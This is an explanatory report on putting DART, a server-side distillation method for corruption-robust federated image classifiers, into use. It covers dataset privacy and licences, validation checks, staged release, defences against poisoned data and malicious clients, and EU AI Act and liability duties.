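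Switching to another source may not solve the problem. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, which includes sensitive pictures of children and nudity, according to Tramèr and colleagues. Prabhu and Birhane warn that a Creative Commons licence settles copyright but not privacy or consent. They also argue that image generators such as BigGAN inherit the problem from their training images. Freire and colleagues note that a public dataset may be legal in one jurisdiction but break data residency rules in another.

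DART needs much less data than large pre-trained models, which benefit from billions of unchecked images, so the problem is easier to solve. An operator could leave out the five CIFAR-100 classes that show people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), which make up 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. DART works almost as well with half the dataset, so losing 5% should hardly matter. At one image per second, a person could check the remaining 47,500 for people in the background in about 13 hours. A consortium could also collect 25,000 photographs of objects itself, or ask people for permission to use theirs.

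## What must an operator decide and check before using it?

For most operators, the safest plan is to run DART once, after the last round of training, and to release the retrained model only if it still works on the clients' own images. The server cannot check this alone because it has no labelled client data. DART gives no protection against malicious clients, so operators have to apply any defence against them before the server retrains the model.

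### When to run DART

In Bekdache and Shanbhag's four-client test, using eight DART runs instead of one raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy only from 81.98% to 83.39%, an average of about 0.2 points per extra run. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Nobody has published the same comparison for 100 clients or for skewed data.

Running DART once, at the end of training, leaves the clients' training unchanged, and no client has to wait while the server works. The run is also easy to undo, because the server still has the averaged model. If an operator instead runs DART in round 200 and discovers in round 600 that it did damage, undoing it means discarding 400 rounds of the clients' work.

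Anyone who implements the method from the August 2025 version of Bekdache and Shanbhag's paper should check the line of pseudocode that decides when to run DART. It tests whether the total number of rounds, rather than the current round, is a multiple of the chosen interval. With 1,000 rounds and an interval of 200, the condition is always true, so the server would retrain the model 1,000 times instead of five. The later supplement corrects this error.

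DART moves work from the clients to the server and may increase the total. In the main experiments, five DART runs would process about 15 times as many image versions as AugMix would add on the clients, if each run reached the 200-pass limit.

Bekdache and Shanbhag plot total training times with one, two and four graphics processors (GPUs) on the server and report that DART still saves time overall, but they give no numbers in minutes. With batches of 64 images, their curves cover only about a quarter of a single run at the 200-pass limit.

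An operator can get a better estimate by timing one pass. If it takes 30 seconds on one GPU, a run of 200 passes takes 100 minutes. Four GPUs could reduce this to 25 minutes at best, but the operator would pay for at least as much GPU time in total. The server can save a little work by computing the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered images once and storing them, since neither the teacher nor those images change during a run. For 50,000 images and ten classes, the stored probabilities take up about 2 MB.

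### What the server cannot see

DART's early stopping uses the loss on held-out public images, which can fall even while accuracy on the clients' images is falling. Under extreme label skew, DART lowered FedAvg's average accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. A model that is less accurate on both is worse whatever share of the images in use is corrupted, but the published procedure would still send it to the clients, so a useful check has to catch this case.

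The server may be able to run a first check using its own labelled images. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlocking the Value of Decentralized Data* that companies often collect datasets to validate their products, and that clients may give the server some data in return for an incentive.

Suppose the server has 1,000 suitable images. Only the images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly affect the comparison. If the averaged model alone is right on 60 and the retrained model alone is right on 20, retraining has lowered accuracy by 4 points, with a standard error of about √80 / 1,000, or 0.9 points. A thousand images are therefore enough to detect a 4-point loss, but not to reliably detect the loss of one or two points that DART usually causes. The large variation between training runs under extreme skew does not affect this comparison, because the operator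 is testing two particular models on the same images.

The weakness of this check is that the server's images may differ from the clients'. Zhu and colleagues met a similar problem with their system, Feddle, in which the server uses labelled data to decide how much weight to give each client's update. When that data came from a different domain, they found a fallback mechanism crucial, because the server often cannot verify that progress on its own data means progress on the clients'.

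### Asking the clients to compare the models

The clients can make the comparison on the right data. Bekdache and Shanbhag do not include such a step, but an operator could add one:

1. Each client keeps some labelled images out of training.
2. After running DART, the server sends the clients both the averaged model and the retrained one.
3. Each client runs both models on its held-out images and on artificially corrupted copies. It counts the images that only the first model gets right and those that only the second gets right.
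4. The clients return these counts, using secure aggregation if they want the server to see only the totals.
5. The server releases the retrained model only if the totals meet a limit that the operator set in advance.

Testing both models on a client's images takes little computation. If a client tests 100 images, each in one clean and three corrupted versions, the two models make 800 predictions. That is about as much work as training on 270 images, or roughly half an ordinary round for a client with 500 images. The client also has to download a second model, which is 45 MB. The bigger drawback is probably that the client can't train on those 100 images, a fifth of its data.

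If the operator has promised differential privacy, the results need noise too. Adding or removing one image changes the difference between the two counts by at most one, so random noise with a standard deviation of about three images is enough for an ε of 0.5. With 1,000 images in total, that is only 0.3 percentage points of the measured change's scale. Each additional result, such as one for each kind of corruption, adds to the total ε.

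Extreme skew makes the check less reliable. If each of ten clients holds only one or two classes, their 1,000 images provide little information about the classes that none of them has. The operator would do better to ask 100 clients for results on ten images each and add up the counts for each class separately. A dishonest client could also falsify its counts. If it held 100 of the 1,000 images, it could shift the measured change by about ten percentage points, and under secure aggregation the server could not identify it.

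The check could also run on special hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new system for training models for its Gboard keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data, and only approved programs inside trusted execution environments can decrypt it. These environments are protected areas of a processor that keep the data secret from the server's operator. In principle, such a program could compare the two models on the clients' data and release only a noisy total. The phones would not have to run either model, but their encrypted data would leave the device.

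### Staged release and rollback

Even a model that passes this check may fail in daily use, so an operator with many users can release it to a small share of them first. Google did this with a Gboard model, in an experiment with 3.5 million devices in each group. Daly and colleagues report that typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same with the new model.

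Google could measure this without labels because users' behaviour showed how well the model worked. An operator of an image classifier needs a similar signal, such as how often radiologists overrule it. A staged release also delays the full launch and exposes the test group to any fault in the model.

A consortium of three hospitals is too small for this kind of experiment. It could instead run the retrained model alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing doctors the retrained model's results. This doubles the computation for each scan, and someone still has to compare both models' predictions with the eventual diagnoses.

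Keeping the old model for a rollback takes only 45 MB of storage. Getting it back onto devices can be slow, because an offline phone keeps the faulty model until it reconnects.

### Tampered public images

DART ignores the labels in the public dataset, so false labels do no harm. Altered or badly chosen images could harm the model, because the images determine where the student must match its teacher and where it can change. Someone who controls the dataset therefore has some influence over the model without being a client.

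In their survey, Raj and colleagues describe external data poisoning, in which an attacker trains a model on samples from outside its normal data, such as images from another domain or random noise. Rejecting unfamiliar samples, a common precaution, would not work well for DART because its public images come from a different source by design. Early stopping also gives little protection because its held-out images come from the same public dataset.

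Freire and colleagues call for tests with noisy, malicious and mismatched public data. Until someone does this for DART, an operator can take some simple precautions:

- Download the dataset from its original publisher and record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file.
- Take the images for early stopping from a second source.
- Have the clients compare the models before release.

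A matching hash shows that the files have not changed since the operator recorded it, but they may have been unsafe to begin with.

### Faults that come from malicious clients

DART uses the averaged model as the teacher, so the student also learns the teacher's faults. If malicious clients have lowered the teacher's accuracy, DART cannot restore it. Comparing the student with the teacher may not reveal the problem, because both have it. The operator should also compare them with a model from an earlier round.

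A backdoor is harder to find because it makes the model give a wrong answer only when the input contains a certain trigger. As *DROP* (2025) explains, such a model can still perform well on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test will miss the backdoor. Distillation on public images is unlikely to remove it if none of the images contains the trigger. *DROP* uses distillation to dilute the effect of poisoned data, so distillation may help in other designs. But DART's student begins as an exact copy of its teacher, including any backdoor, and nobody appears to have tested whether distillation removes it.

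Defences have to act earlier, when the server combines the clients' models. One option is to replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' models. For a single parameter, this is the ordinary median. If five clients return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 20, the average is 4.84 but the median is 1.1. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, showed how to compute the geometric median with several rounds of secure averaging, so the server doesn't need its own data or access to individual updates. The method can fail if more than half of the clients in a round are malicious.

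Some defences can work even when most clients are malicious, if the server has labelled data. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server measures each returned model's loss on trusted images, sorts the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group. If the losses are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 2.3 and 2.6, it averages the first three models.

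The method requires only one honest client besides the server, but the server's images must come from the same distribution as the clients'. Every client must also take part in every round, which suits hospitals better than phones. If the clients' data is skewed, the server might wrongly exclude an honest hospital that treats unusual cases.

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, by Mai and colleagues (April 2026), relaxes the requirement on the data. The server had only 900 labelled photographs, which came from another collection and included no frogs, one of the clients' ten classes. A model trained on these photographs alone reached at most about 22% accuracy. The server used them to reject the half of the updates that seemed least likely to reduce its own loss. It then combined the remaining updates with a geometric median and briefly trained the model on the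 photographs.

The table shows clean accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for a small network with 1,000 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3:

| Share of malicious clients | Geometric median only | With filtering | With filtering and server training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.8 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| 30% | 66.1 | 56.6 | 70.3 |
| 60% | 9.0 | 9.9 | 53.6 |

Filtering alone made the model worse when 30% of the clients were malicious, probably because it also removed honest updates that the median could have used. Server training alone did not help much, reaching only 9.3% accuracy when 60% of the clients were malicious. Combining the two worked well, although it lowered accuracy by about two points when every client was honest.

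The defences differ in what they need from the server:

| Defence | Server data | Must the server see individual updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median (Pillutla and colleagues) | None | No |
| FedAgain (Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues) | None | Yes |
| Grouping by loss (Kritharakis and colleagues) | Labelled, like the clients' data | Yes |
| Filtering and server training (Mai and colleagues) | Labelled, may differ from the clients' data | Yes |

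Synthetic data is another possibility. Lancaster University's *Synthetic Data-Driven Conformity Scoring Framework for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a defence using it protects better against both manipulated updates and backdoors.

DART's unlabelled images cannot replace the labelled data that these defences use. But DART works with any method of combining the models, so an operator could run it after one of these defences. The geometric median fits best because it keeps the benefits of secure aggregation. No published experiment has tested DART together with such a defence.

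### Who answers for the retrained model?

In ordinary federated averaging, the server combines what the clients send into a global model. With DART, the server's operator also retrains the model on data that the clients never saw. A client that receives only the finished model cannot tell legitimate retraining from manipulation by a hostile server. The contract between the parties should therefore specify who chooses the public dataset, who approves the retrained model and who can order a rollback.

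Under the EU AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider. This is normally the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the earlier example, that could be the software company in Boston, even though it is outside the EU. Someone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, so a hospital that bought an approved model and ran DART on it might take on the provider's duties.

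Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings, and the provider must state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against tampering with the training data or the model. The article sets no minimum score, so a good result on CIFAR-10-C would not prove compliance. DART changes both clean and robust accuracy, so the provider would need to measure both again after the final run.

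When these duties apply depends on the type of system. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 15 does not yet apply in December 2026 to a tumour classifier regulated as a medical device. An operator whose system falls in the same group as job-applicant screening should confirm that the postponement is in force before relying on it.

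The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable for harm as a manufacturer.

### Dataset licences and records

A dataset that anyone can download may still have restrictions on its use. ImageNet's terms of access allow only non-commercial research and education, and Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. A company that followed the published DART experiments to build a commercial product could therefore breach those terms. It is less clear whether a restriction on images also covers a model trained on them, so a company would do better to choose images whose licence clearly permits commercial training.

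For each DART run, the operator should record:

- the dataset's source, version, licence and hash
- the program, its settings and its random seed
- the model before and after retraining
- the results of the checks and the name of the person who approved the release

The settings differ between versions of the paper, so it matters which version an operator follows. Bekdache and Shanbhag used a loss weight of 12 in the August 2025 version and 10 in a later version.

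Google's new system shows how outsiders could verify part of such a record. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that the programs allowed to process its data appear in a public log. However, data that the operator loads while a program is running does not become public, and the operator could load a public image dataset this way. For outsiders to verify which dataset was used, the program itself would have to contain the dataset's hash and refuse any other files.

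### Is anyone using it?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have reported retraining a production federated model on public images to make it robust to noise or blur. The nearest precedent comes from speech recognition. Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2022) trained a Google model on real phones to recognise spoken keywords (*Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*). The data on the phones did not cover every situation, so they combined federated training with training on central data. The resulting models did better in live experiments with users. Adding server data to federated training can therefore help in production, but the purpose here was to fill gaps in the clients' data, and the method was not DART.

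The system from Daly and colleagues could make DART unnecessary for some operators, though they do not mention training for noisy or damaged inputs. If a server can train on clients' encrypted data inside protected hardware, it could apply AugMix to their labelled images without giving the clients extra training work. This should work better than using unlabelled pictures of other things.

Google has used the approach only for models with up to 10 million parameters, slightly fewer than a ResNet-18 has, and says that much larger ones may need GPUs. The protected hardware also has known security weaknesses. A hospital whose contracts forbid scans from leaving the building may not be able to upload them even encrypted, whereas DART would let the scans stay on site.
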